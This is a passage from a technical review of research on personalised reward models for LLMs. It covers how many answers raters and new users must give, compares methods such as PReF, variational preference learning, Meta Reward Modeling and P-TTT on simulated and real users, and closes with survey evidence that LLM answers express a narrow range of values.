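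The conflict with the formula is smaller than it looks, because the formula counts only the answers used to measure the model's loss. Barreto and colleagues apply it to a model that adapts to each person by treating adaptation as part of the model. A rater must then give some answers for adaptation and at least one more to measure the loss. If adaptation takes 30 answers, each rater must give at least 31, so 10,000 answers can come from about 320 raters. With W and B as in the table, the limit on the gap is then 0.038. It falls to 0.026 if 250 raters give 40 answers each, because an extra answer from an existing rater reduces the noise without requiring another 30 for adaptation. For a model that adapts, the limit is therefore lower with fewer raters who each give several extra answers than with as many raters as possible.

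Fewer answers are enough if the developer only wants to know how much people differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that two linked answers per rater can be used to estimate how much people's scores vary. The method trains a model to predict how often one person will make a given pair of choices (49% in the game), and compares this with the rate expected if the choices were independent. The two answers can be to different prompts, so raters don't have to repeat a question.

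Ranking LLMs by their average score across users takes somewhat more. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) examines how often each person must repeat a comparison on the same task when users' scores can differ in any way. If Δ is the smallest gap between two LLMs' average scores, the number of repeats must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), so halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats. A simpler method, which estimates each person's scores and averages them, needs at least four times as many repeats whenever the gap halves. Another method randomly varies the number of repeats and needs only a constant number on average, so most people could answer a few questions while a minority answered many.

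Learning each person's preferences takes still more data, but the amount is much smaller if people's tastes have a common structure. *Preference Completion (2015)* studies users who compare items from a fixed list, as in film recommendations, and whose scores are weighted sums of r hidden features. It proves that each user must make at least about r(1 + items/users) comparisons, and that a number larger by only logarithmic factors is enough. With five hidden features, 1,000 items and 10,000 users, the minimum is about 5.5 comparisons per user. If the developer modelled each user separately, the number would grow with the length of the list. LLM answers don't come from a fixed list, so these numbers don't apply directly, but they suggest that each rater should answer at least as many questions as there are features to learn.

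Existing datasets often fall short of this. Aiyer and Shao point out that a January 2024 dataset from Chatbot Arena contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. If the votes included user IDs, that would be enough to estimate how much users differ, but not to learn what each user wants.

### Shared features and personal weights

The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues gives every answer a list of features and every user a list of weights:

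r_h(x, y) = φ(x, y) · w_h

Here h is the user, x is the prompt and y is the answer. The features φ(x, y) are d numbers that describe the answer and are the same for every user. The weights w_h are d numbers that represent how much user h likes or dislikes each feature. To get the score, the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results.

Suppose the features are length and formality, and answer A scores 1.3 higher than answer B on length and 0.8 lower on formality. For a user with weights of 1 and 1, A's reward is 0.5 higher than B's, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 62% chance that this user picks A. For a user who dislikes length, with weights of −1 and 1, A's reward is 2.1 lower and the chance is 11%.

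Nobody has to choose the features or ask raters to explain their tastes. The procedure is:

1. Developers take an existing LLM and replace its final layer with one that outputs d numbers. They also create a list of d weights for each rater.
2. For each comparison, the model calculates the features of both answers, and combines the differences with the weights of the rater who made the choice. Training adjusts the shared network and that rater's weights to make the actual choice more probable.
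3. After training, developers freeze the shared network.
4. A new user compares a few pairs of answers. Developers calculate the feature differences for each pair and fit only the new user's d weights.

The last step is logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a binary outcome from a weighted sum. It takes little compute, and fitting it can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. LoRe and a method called PReF use the same linear form.

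A model with too few features can't represent all the ways raters differ, while one with too many may turn into a collection of separate individual models that are of little use for a new user. Barreto and colleagues suggest that each feature can be read as a criterion people use, but the data doesn't determine the features uniquely. The predictions stay the same if we double a feature and halve everyone's weight on it, or if we replace length and formality with their sum and difference and adjust the weights to match. A learned feature may therefore be a mixture of several recognisable qualities.

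Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, had already analysed a very similar model, which also learns a shared representation from all raters and freezes it for new users. Their guarantees require the raters' weights to be diverse enough to cover every dimension of the representation. If no rater cares about humour, for instance, the model can't learn to recognise it from their data, however much they provide, and it will work badly for a new user who loves jokes. Recruiting raters with unusual tastes can therefore be more useful than adding more raters with typical ones.

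### Tests on simulated users

To control how much users disagreed, Barreto and colleagues simulated them. They defined 13 features of an answer, including its length, its average sentence length, its share of adjectives, how often neighbouring words alliterate, and its share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user likes or dislikes each feature, which makes 8,192 possible users. A user always chooses the answer that better suits those tastes. The reward model is trained only on these choices and has to learn its own features.

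In the standard experiment, each user had a 70% chance of liking each feature. Sixty simulated raters labelled comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with answers from various LLMs. Barreto and colleagues trained a model with 32 features on these labels, starting from Gemma 1.1 2B, a small LLM. They then adapted it to 500 new users and tested it on new comparisons.

| Answers from each new user | Accuracy |
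|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled model trained on the same data was right 62.6% of the time. Personalising with ten answers beat it by 8 percentage points, and with 30 answers by 14, although the 99% confidence interval at 30 is wide (plus or minus 8 points). With five answers or fewer, personalised predictions were worse than the pooled model's.

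That loss is probably avoidable. Ten comparisons can't determine 32 weights, so the result depends heavily on where the fitting starts and when it stops. If the fitting had started from the average rater's weights and moved away from them only as evidence accumulated, as in the shrinkage formula, one or two answers should have done little harm.

The method also needed many answers from the raters before it could work with only a few from each new user. Training used 6,000 updates of 32 comparisons each, or 192,000 labels, which is about 3,200 per rater. In the tests by Cai and colleagues on human judgements of summaries, each known rater supplied only 100 or 150 training comparisons. The simulated raters also never contradicted themselves. The 70% accuracy after ten answers was therefore reached in good conditions, and is probably higher than a developer would get with real people.

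Other results agree with the theory. When the simulated users' tastes became more varied, the pooled model's accuracy fell, while the accuracy of the reward-feature model with at least 32 features hardly changed. Both models did worse when the raters came from a population with a different mix of tastes from the new users, but the drop was much larger for the pooled model.

Accuracy also rose as the number of raters increased from 20 to 100. But Barreto and colleagues lengthened the training in proportion, so each rater still supplied about the same number of labels, and the experiment with 100 raters used five times as many labels as the one with 20. The result therefore doesn't test the claim that a fixed labelling budget should go to more raters.

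Barreto and colleagues also used the models to select answers. For each prompt, two larger versions of Gemma wrote 40 answers in total, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. After adapting to 30 comparisons from a simulated user, the reward-feature model picked the better answer for that user more often than the pooled model did, and its advantage grew with the number of answers available. A larger set is more likely to include an answer that fits an unusual taste, but the pooled model can't identify that answer.

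The reward-feature model did no better than variational preference learning, which infers a profile from a user's answers, in a test with four simulated raters. Each rater cared about only one quality: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. Both methods were right in about 61.5% of cases. All four raters were in the training data, so the test doesn't show which method adapts better to new people.

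### Features learned without rater labels

The main evidence for recording who answered is the failed warm start described earlier, in which Barreto and colleagues refitted only the last layer of a pooled model to each new user's ten answers. The reward-feature model adapts to new users in the same way, but the pooled model had learned its features without rater IDs.

| Model | Accuracy for new users |
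|---|---|
| Pooled model, unchanged | 62.6% |
| Pooled model, last layer refitted to ten answers | 62.9% |
| Reward-feature model, ten answers | 70.5% |

The failure probably occurs because pooled training favours only information that helps predict the average choice. In this population, most people like each feature, so the average preference is roughly for more of all 13. A network can therefore fit the pooled data well by measuring the features' total, without representing each one separately. But two users with opposite tastes in length and alliteration may respond to the same total in opposite ways, and refitting the last layer can't recover information that the earlier layers discarded.

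When the data includes rater IDs, learning separate features can improve the network's predictions. Suppose half the raters always choose the longer answer and half always choose the shorter one. Without IDs, their choices cancel out in training, but a model with IDs can predict every choice by measuring length and weighting it in opposite directions for the two groups.

However, the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The pooled model's last layer had 1,024 weights to fit to ten answers, while the reward-feature model had only 32, so the pooled model may have failed partly because it had too many weights for so little data. Barreto and colleagues also used the same learning rate for both models and did not search extensively for the best settings. A cleaner test would train the reward-feature model twice, once with the true rater IDs and once with the IDs shuffled at random, so that any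 difference in accuracy would come from the IDs alone.

Barreto and colleagues also tested an architecture based on Park and colleagues' work, which puts a small neural network between the LLM and the personal weights. It was right 52% to 55% of the time with ten answers per user and 56% to 57% with 100, which is below the pooled model. They attribute this to fitting so many parameters to so little data. Their version learned the small network together with the new users' weights, whereas Park and colleagues also describe a procedure that learns the network from earlier raters and then freezes it. The poor result therefore shows the danger of fitting too much at once, but it is little evidence about how the frozen version would perform.

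Some researchers claim that a model can learn to adapt without rater IDs. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) represent each answer as a list of numbers and subtract the rejected answer's numbers from the chosen one's. They find the directions in which these differences vary most and use them as features. If half the raters choose long answers and half choose short ones, the average difference in length is zero but the spread is large, so this method can identify length as a feature where pooled training would miss it.

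The method can also find features that nobody cares about. Reversing a choice only flips the sign of the difference, so the directions with the most spread depend mainly on how the answers vary and hardly at all on what people chose. If the answers vary a lot in length, for example, length will stand out whether people disagree about it or ignore it. The method should work when people's tastes differ in the same ways as the answers do, and a new user's comparisons can then show which of these matter to them.

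*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting (2024)* instead trains an ensemble, a set of models that all fit the pooled data but differ in how they handle ambiguous cases. It then gives more weight to the models that best match a new user's answers. This can work if one of the models resolves the ambiguities as the user would. An ensemble is less likely to contain a good match for someone whose preferences contradict the pooled data, because every model in it was trained to fit that data.

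Rater IDs are therefore not strictly necessary for adaptation, but they provide information that these methods lack. *Learning Correlated Reward Models (2025)* shows, for a standard statistical model of choice, that pairwise comparisons alone can't reveal which preferences tend to occur together, and recommends asking people to pick the best of three answers. Linking each rater's answers, as in conjoint analysis, is another way to learn which preferences occur together.

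### Reward models in place of users

Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as simulated users, because real people don't judge answers by a formula with 13 known features. They used eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM, the dataset that Dong and colleagues used. In each round, they trained on the choices of all but one reward model, then adapted to the remaining one with 50 comparisons. In most cases, the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the pooled model and the version with a refitted last layer.

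The selection of comparisons favoured personalisation. Because the reward models tend to agree, Barreto and colleagues removed every comparison on which two or fewer of them disagreed with the majority, from both the training and test data. With eight users, every remaining comparison splits them 5–3 or 4–4, so a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can be right at most 62.5% of the time. With ten users, the limit is 70%.

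This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can learn differences, but it doesn't show how much personalisation would help across a normal mix of prompts. In Dong and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM, at least three of the eight simulated users dissented on only 16% of comparisons. A similar filter that kept only those comparisons would have removed 84% of the data, and a pooled model could have satisfied nearly everyone on most of the comparisons removed.

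Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real people, because each reward model averages the preferences of the many people whose choices trained it. Real people may differ more in taste than the reward models do, but they also contradict themselves and answer fewer questions. Most of the tests on PRISM and Reddit summaries showed only small gains.

### Giving the examples to an LLM instead

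Barreto and colleagues tested whether a developer could skip the training and put a user's earlier choices in an LLM's prompt instead. Given ten choices from a simulated user, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both leading LLMs in 2024, predicted the next choice about as well as a coin toss.

The test was difficult for the LLMs. An LLM is unlikely to guess from ten examples that someone likes alliteration and dislikes adverbs. The prompt also included instructions to "act as an impartial judge" and be as objective as possible. It presented the examples as help in understanding the task, without mentioning that they came from one person whose tastes the LLM should predict.

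When Barreto and colleagues simulated a user who cared only about helpfulness, the LLMs did better, but the examples still didn't help. Gemini was right 63.4% of the time without examples and 62.0% with ten, and GPT-4o was right 63.9% of the time with ten. Both seem to have relied on their default standard for a good answer, which happened to resemble this user's. Current LLMs are much more capable, so these results are weak evidence of how well they could do with a clearer prompt.

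*Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar problem in small reward models trained specifically to use such examples. The models, based on LLMs with about half a billion and one billion parameters, read a user's earlier comparisons before scoring a new answer. When the researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those comparisons, so that the examples described someone with the opposite tastes, 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

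The models did make some use of the examples. On one dataset, including them raised training accuracy from about 49% to at least 97%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models may have used shortcuts, such as recognising a user by the questions they had asked before, which would help much less with new users and new questions.

Their alternative uses each comparison to change a small set of the model's weights, strengthening its response to answers like the chosen one and weakening its response to those like the rejected one. Swapping the labels reverses the change, so the model can't treat the two answers as interchangeable. The method improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best existing methods. Like the reward-feature model, it keeps most of the network the same for everyone and stores what it learns about a user in a limited set of personal weights.

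## Learning a new user's preferences from a few answers

A developer who represents each user's preferences with a few personal weights must estimate those weights for new users. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) proposes PReF, which learns shared reward functions from earlier users and then chooses which questions to ask a new one. PReF beat a pooled model after five answers from simulated users, but the best later methods have beaten the pooled model by only one or two percentage points with real people, and several methods have done worse.

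### How PReF learns from earlier users

Like the reward-feature model, PReF gives each user personal weights on a set of shared base reward functions. Training the functions and the weights together is unstable, because many combinations of the two give the same predictions and training can settle on a poor one. PReF therefore starts from a rough solution:

1. Developers arrange the choices in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers.
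2. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a large table by two smaller ones, produces a few numbers for each user and a few for each pair.
3. A network learns to predict the numbers for each pair from the text, so that it can also score answers outside the table.
4. Further training adjusts the network and the users' weights together to make the actual choices more probable, with a penalty on large weights.

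Without the second step, results varied much more between training runs, especially for new users. The table is useful only if several people judge the same pairs. PRISM's participants did not, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to simulate the missing judgements.

### Choosing the next question

For a new user, PReF freezes the network and fits only the weights, again with a penalty on large ones. It keeps a record, H, of how much the user's answers so far have revealed about each weight:

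H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + βI

uncertainty about a new pair = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d)

Here d lists the differences between two answers' scores on the base functions, p is the predicted probability that the user picks the first answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are two base functions, length and formality, and H contains 4 for length, 0.25 for formality and zeros elsewhere. A pair that differs by 1 in length has an uncertainty of 0.5 and a pair that differs by 1 in formality has an uncertainty of 2, so PReF would ask about formality next.

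The factor p(1 − p) gives less weight to questions whose answers the model can already predict. It is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and about 0.05 when the model is 95% confident of one. In the tests, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 chosen at random.

### Results with simulated users

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on two datasets. In Attributes, GPT-4o simulated 84 users, each with two preferences, such as for concise and humorous answers. In their version of PRISM, GPT-4o used the profiles of about 1,500 real participants to choose answers on their behalf. The PRISM results therefore measure how well PReF predicts the choices GPT-4o made for these participants.

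The main measure was AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If we randomly pick one comparison in which the user chose answer A and one in which the user chose answer B, the AUC-ROC is the chance that the model gave A a higher probability in the first than in the second. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

With fewer than ten answers from each new user, PReF's AUC-ROC was 10% to 15% higher than the pooled model's. An individual model needed more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance, and PReF matched it with about one twenty-fifth of the data. The researchers also used the reward models to guide an LLM's answers, and an LLM judge compared these with unpersonalised answers. PReF's win rate was about 10% higher than the pooled model's on PRISM and more than 25% higher on Attributes.

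The design of both datasets favours personalisation. The users in Attributes cover every combination of two traits, so their opposite tastes cancel out in a pooled model. For PRISM, the researchers kept only controversial prompts and had an LLM rewrite one answer in each pair to suit a randomly chosen participant.

PRISM's participants had also written instructions for how a chatbot should behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF's responses after five answers and 80.2% after ten. But PReF had learned from simulated choices and an LLM judged the results, so this doesn't show that real people's choices are a better guide than their instructions.

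### A test with volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, although an appendix reports results for 25. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons and used them to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a personalised revision of it. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some preferred it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

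This is encouraging, because the base functions came entirely from the simulated users in Attributes. But the study didn't compare PReF with a pooled reward model. To personalise an answer, the system generated many revisions in different styles and kept the one that scored highest for the volunteer. A pooled model choosing from the same revisions might also have beaten the default, particularly if volunteers with such similar backgrounds liked the same style.

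### Inferring a hidden user variable

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, had earlier treated a user's tastes as a hidden variable, z, that a network can infer from the user's choices:

1. An encoder network reads several of one user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution for z. The distribution is wide if the comparisons reveal little.
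2. The reward model receives a value of z drawn from this distribution, along with the prompt and the answer, and returns a score.
3. Training adjusts both networks to make the user's choices more probable, but penalises the encoder for moving the distribution away from a standard one.

The penalty works somewhat like shrinkage, because it keeps users near the standard distribution unless their answers justify moving them away from it. The model needs no further training for a new user, since the encoder only has to process that user's comparisons. Poddar and colleagues report improvements of 10% to 25% over existing methods on language datasets with conflicting preferences.

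Later studies found little or no advantage over a pooled model. One known problem is posterior collapse, in which the encoder avoids the penalty by giving every user the same distribution, and the reward model learns to ignore z. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* attributes this to sparse feedback and to inferring each user's tastes in isolation.

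That paper's own method, variational reward factorization, replaces the standard distribution with a mixture of preference types learned from all users. It also gives more weight to comparisons whose estimates have lower variance. If one comparison gives an estimate of 2 with a variance of 1, and another gives 0 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is (2/1 + 0/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 1.6, much closer to the more certain value. The method compares this estimate with each preference type and gives the closest types the most weight in the user's reward.

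### Learning where to start

Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling trains the starting weights, w₀, by adapting them to one rater at a time. Each adaptation step gives the rater personal weights w = w₀ − α∇L(w₀), where L is the usual training loss on 10% of the rater's comparisons and α is the step size. Training then updates both w₀ and the base reward functions to reduce the loss on the other 90%, counting raters with high loss more heavily.

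A new user's model starts at the learned starting point, w₀, and is adjusted in one or a few steps using that user's answers. For new PRISM users, the full method was right 64.9% of the time, compared with 64.5% when hard-to-predict raters were not given extra influence. Without the learned start, the method did worse than the pooled model, as it did for known raters.

The method uses only two base functions, and adding more did not noticeably improve the results. With two functions, the ranking of responses depends only on the balance between the two weights, so the model can describe differences in taste along only one dimension. Real tastes surely vary in more ways, but a few noisy answers from each person may not be enough to learn them.

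### Updating the model on the user's comparisons

P-TTT, the method that Wang and colleagues developed after finding that reward models barely noticed reversed labels, changes the network itself when a user arrives:

1. The model reads one of the user's earlier comparisons and represents the chosen and rejected answers as two lists of numbers, k⁺ and k⁻.
2. It changes a small set of weights, W, to W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ. Here v is a direction derived from the layer that produces the score, and η is the size of the change.
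3. After repeating this for each comparison, it scores new answers with the updated weights and no longer needs to read the old comparisons.

In Wang and colleagues' simplified analysis of one layer, an update raises a new answer's score in proportion to its similarity to the chosen answer minus its similarity to the rejected one. If these similarities are 0.8 and 0.3, the increase is proportional to 0.5. They train the whole model beforehand on many users' choices so that such updates help predict further choices.

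| Benchmark | Pooled model | Meta Reward Modeling | P-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 49.9% | 69.6% | 75.4% |
| UF-P-4 | 58.4% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 48.8% | 58.2% | 61.3% |

These results are for the smaller of the two LLMs tested. When the labels were swapped, 78% of P-TTT's previously correct predictions changed, compared with 14% for models that read the history as text. Some predictions should stay the same after the swap, because the shared part of the model also contributes to the score.

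P-TTT clearly uses the direction of a user's choices, but all three benchmarks use simulated users. On two of them, the pooled model did no better than guessing. This suggests that the simulated users' preferences cancelled each other out, whereas real users' preferences rarely conflict so completely.

### Gains on real people

The table compares pooled and adapted models for new users. The paper that introduced variational reward factorization reports the results for that method and for PReF, and the rest come from Cai and colleagues. The pooled scores differ between the two studies partly because the studies started from different LLMs.

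| Method | New users | Pooled model | Adapted model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational reward factorization | Simulated, PersonalLLM | 90.5% | 95.1% | +4.6 |
| PReF | Simulated, PersonalLLM | 90.5% | 81.1% | −9.4 |
| Variational reward factorization | Real, Reddit TL;DR | 60.4% | 62.4% | +2.0 |
| Variational reward factorization | Real, PRISM | 60.2% | 61.6% | +1.4 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Real, Reddit TL;DR | 68.2% | 69.5% | +1.3 |
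| Meta Reward Modeling | Real, PRISM | 64.2% | 64.9% | +0.7 |
| Variational preference learning | Real, PRISM | 64.2% | 64.0% | −0.2 |
| LoRe | Real, PRISM | 64.2% | 63.1% | −1.1 |
| PAL | Real, PRISM | 64.2% | 61.4% | −2.8 |

The best gains on real people are therefore between 0.7 and 2 points, or one extra correct prediction in every 50 to 140 comparisons. Cai and colleagues averaged 20 random splits of the users, so their gains are probably not due to chance. But they are small, and switching the underlying model to a newer ready-made reward model raised the accuracy of Meta Reward Modeling for new users by a further 0.3 to 0.6 points.

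The datasets may understate how much people differ. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, point out that raters often work from strict rubrics and that a few people supply much of the data. When raters follow a rubric, their answers partly reflect the rubric rather than their own preferences. Their method, PAL, describes each user as a weighted mixture of a few learned prototypes. On PRISM, it scored 0.6 points above the pooled model in the variational factorization paper but 2.8 points below it in the tests by Cai and colleagues, so differences of this size also depend on how researchers set up the methods.

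PReF's failure on PersonalLLM is the clearest case of adaptation making predictions worse. Its accuracy for known users was 94.4%, about 4 points above the pooled model's, so its base functions must have captured useful differences. It failed because it estimated new users' weights poorly. PReF was also less accurate than the pooled model for new users in two less diverse populations, by 8.6 and 4.2 points.

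A likely cause is that PReF's penalty pulls a new user's weights towards zero rather than towards the average rater's weights. Suppose a user's first answer favours the shorter of two equally accurate responses. PReF then gives brevity a positive weight but leaves the weight on accuracy at zero, even if every earlier rater cared about accuracy. This does little harm in Attributes, where tastes cancel out and the average is uninformative, but much more in this version of PersonalLLM, where a pooled model is already right 90% of the time.

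### How many answers are enough

According to the shrinkage formula, a method that needs several answers to catch up with the pooled model either starts from the wrong estimate or adjusts it too much after each answer. Shenfeld and colleagues report that PReF overtook the pooled model after five answers. The reward-feature model was behind the pooled model after five answers and ahead after ten. Both results are for simulated users.

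PAL appears to learn even faster. After ten answers from each new user, it predicted their preferences correctly 91.6% of the time, compared with 55% for a pooled model. After 20 answers, it was as accurate as it was for known users. But in this version of Reddit TL;DR, preferences depended only on length, with a majority preferring longer summaries and a minority preferring shorter ones, so PAL only had to identify which group each new user belonged to.

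Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on the error for new users in a simplified version of PAL. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is:

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m)

N is the number of raters, m is the number of answers from the new user, K is the number of prototypes, and D is the length of the list of numbers that represents each response. Halving the second term takes four times as many answers from the new user. More answers from that user do not reduce the first term, which depends on how well the model has learned from the raters' data what people's tastes have in common.

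No study of real people gives an exact number of answers at which adaptation starts to help. Meta Reward Modeling was ahead with 50 comparisons from each new TL;DR rater and with about three conversations from each new PRISM participant. All the methods that Cai and colleagues tested became more accurate as users gave more answers, but LoRe needed a larger number of answers to improve noticeably. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain from adaptation with up to 50 comparisons. A careful method can therefore start with a handful of answers, but present evidence suggests a gain of about a point or two from the first 50.

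### Users unlike any rater

A reward model may still fit a user poorly after many answers if no rater shares that user's tastes. PAL and LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, represent every user as a mixture of learned components, with positive weights that add up to 1. If all the components favour long answers, even slightly, the model for a new user who dislikes long answers will favour them too, however many short answers the user picks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not generalise to users outside the range of its prototypes.

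PReF allows negative weights, so it could represent this user if its base functions measure length. It still can't represent a taste for a quality that none of its functions measure, such as humour. Asking more questions doesn't help in either case.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study models that use a new user's choices as examples and adapt without changing their parameters. They prove that a simple model of this kind can predict the wrong probabilities for some users even after unlimited answers. The model averages the user's choices and converts the average into preference weights by a fixed linear rule, but the average doesn't grow in proportion to the strength of a preference. Suppose each question varies one feature by 1 point. A true weight of 1 gives an average of 0.46 and a true weight of 4 gives 0.96. A rule that correctly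 converts 0.46 into 1 will convert 0.96 into 2.1 instead of 4.

Such errors can reverse the predicted choice. Suppose a user's weights are 4 for length and 1 for formality, and answer A is 1 point longer while answer B is 3 points more formal. The user should prefer A by 4 to 3, but if the model estimates the length weight as 2.1, it scores B higher, by 3 to 2.1.

Sun and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to adapt to unseen users, but their proof covers only this simple model. Logistic regression, which PReF uses, accounts for the curve and can recover the weights from enough varied comparisons if the features are right. Larger networks still seem to be less accurate for new people whose tastes fall outside the training range. A version of GPT-2 trained on simulated people was right 69.4% of the time for such people, compared with 92.5% for new people with familiar tastes.

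Their remedy is to record how long people take to answer, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. With response times, GPT-2's accuracy for unfamiliar tastes rose to 87.5%. They also tested this on 42 real people who chose between pairs of foods. After 16 answers from the new people, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5%. Response times may be less informative for chatbot answers, because a long text takes time to read even when the choice is easy.

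It is hard to tell how many real users have such unusual tastes. Meta Reward Modeling's average accuracy was 37.9%, below chance, for the 10% of new PRISM users whose choices it predicted worst. Luck could produce nearly the same figure even if the model served all users equally well. If its true accuracy were 65% for every user and each user had ten test comparisons, the worst-scoring 10% would average about 37%. Identifying the users whose choices the model really predicts poorly would require more test comparisons from each person.

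## Community Alignment: how similar answers hide disagreement

A reward model can also miss a preference that raters never had a chance to show. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are grieving. Some people would like the reply to mention their faith, and others would not. If raters have to choose between two secular replies, their choices can't show who would have preferred a mention of faith.

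Small differences between answers cause nearly the same problem. Suppose that, in the reward-feature model, half the raters have a weight of 2 on religious content and half have a weight of −2. If two otherwise equal answers differ by 1 in religious content, the first group picks the more religious one 88% of the time and the second group 12%. If the answers differ by only 0.1, the figures are 55% and 45%, and it takes roughly 75 times as many comparisons to tell which group a rater belongs to. Raters asked the same question twice would repeat their choice 79% of the time with the larger difference, but only about half the time with the smaller one. A researcher who saw only the more similar answers could easily conclude that nobody had firm preferences about religious content.

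### What PRISM can measure

Many tests of personalisation with real people use PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in late 2023 and described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They asked 1,500 people to hold six conversations each with LLMs: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. In each conversation, participants wrote the opening message, saw replies from up to four of 21 LLMs, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the LLM they had rated highest, which gave two replies at each later turn. Beforehand, participants had also described their values and how they wanted an AI to behave.

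PRISM therefore shows what different people ask about, how strongly they prefer one reply to another, and whether their choices match their stated wishes. It is much less useful for measuring disagreement, because nearly every prompt has only one rater. Kirk and colleagues did find a few clusters of near-identical prompts, and preferences still differed within them. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had asked whether God exists.

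In the US sample, the most popular LLM would be a participant's favourite only 45% of the time if it appeared beside three others chosen at random, compared with 25% by chance. Differences in taste may explain only part of the other 55%, because ratings are noisy and an LLM may answer one prompt well and the next one badly.

Two design choices make PRISM's answers more alike. The LLMs were told to stay within 50 words, so participants had little chance to show a preference for long or short answers. At later turns, both answers came from the same LLM, and participants scored them more similarly than answers from different LLMs.

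### A survey with contrasting answers

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, tested whether people would show more varied preferences if the answers differed more. The polling company YouGov surveyed 3,000 people in each of five countries: the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and chose one of four answers to each. One was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta LLM. The researchers hand-picked the other three so that two expressed opposite values and the third was balanced.

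For 70% of the prompts, the answers varied on one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Traditional values stress religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give these less importance and favour reason and individual choice.
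- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Survival values put economic and physical security first, and tend to go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values favour environmental protection, equality for women and minorities, and a say in political and economic decisions.

Even answers to a factual question can differ in this way. When the question was who the Normans were, the traditional answer was that they were a noble people who brought honour and chivalry to the medieval world, while the secular-rational answer was that they gained power through military technology and administrative skill.

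Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, with many on either side. They also gave the prompts to 21 LLMs and had GPT-4o judge which values the answers expressed. In English, almost all the LLMs' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest-scoring LLM outputs.

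### How much of the spread is real

The 41% is weak evidence that people's values differ, because each person's score depends on very few choices. A participant saw about seven prompts on each of the two dimensions. The main analysis left out every choice of the default answer, which US participants picked 61% of the time, so a typical US score on one dimension averages only about three choices. If participants had picked at random among the three remaining answers, about 40% of them would still have scored 0.5 or more on both dimensions. An LLM's score averages about 21 prompts per dimension, so it varies much less by chance.

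Leaving out the default answer also removed many choices that favoured the values LLMs usually express. When Zhang and colleagues put these choices back, people's scores moved towards self-expression. Many people still scored on the survival side, and the scores remained balanced between traditional and secular-rational values. This shift is also biased, because the default answer often gave people a second way to choose self-expression.

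Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have chosen for reasons unrelated to values. The secular-rational answer about the Normans was full of academic jargon, so some people may have picked the traditional one because it was easier to read. A better test of stable differences would check whether people who tended to choose traditional answers on one half of the prompts also did so on the other half.

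The evidence that the LLMs' answers were similar is stronger. On average across LLMs, when one LLM wrote four answers to the same prompt, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly an LLM picks its words, did not reliably make the values in its answers more varied, though some LLMs gave more traditional and survival answers in Hindi. A rater who wanted a traditional answer in English would usually have had none to choose.

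### Generating answers that differ

If an LLM gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, four independent answers will include at least one traditional answer about 15% of the time. Reaching 60% would take about 23 answers, too many for a rater to read. Zhang and colleagues instead asked the LLM to write four answers together that represented diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Sets of four then included a traditional answer 60% of the time and a survival answer 53% of the time, although the instruction named neither.

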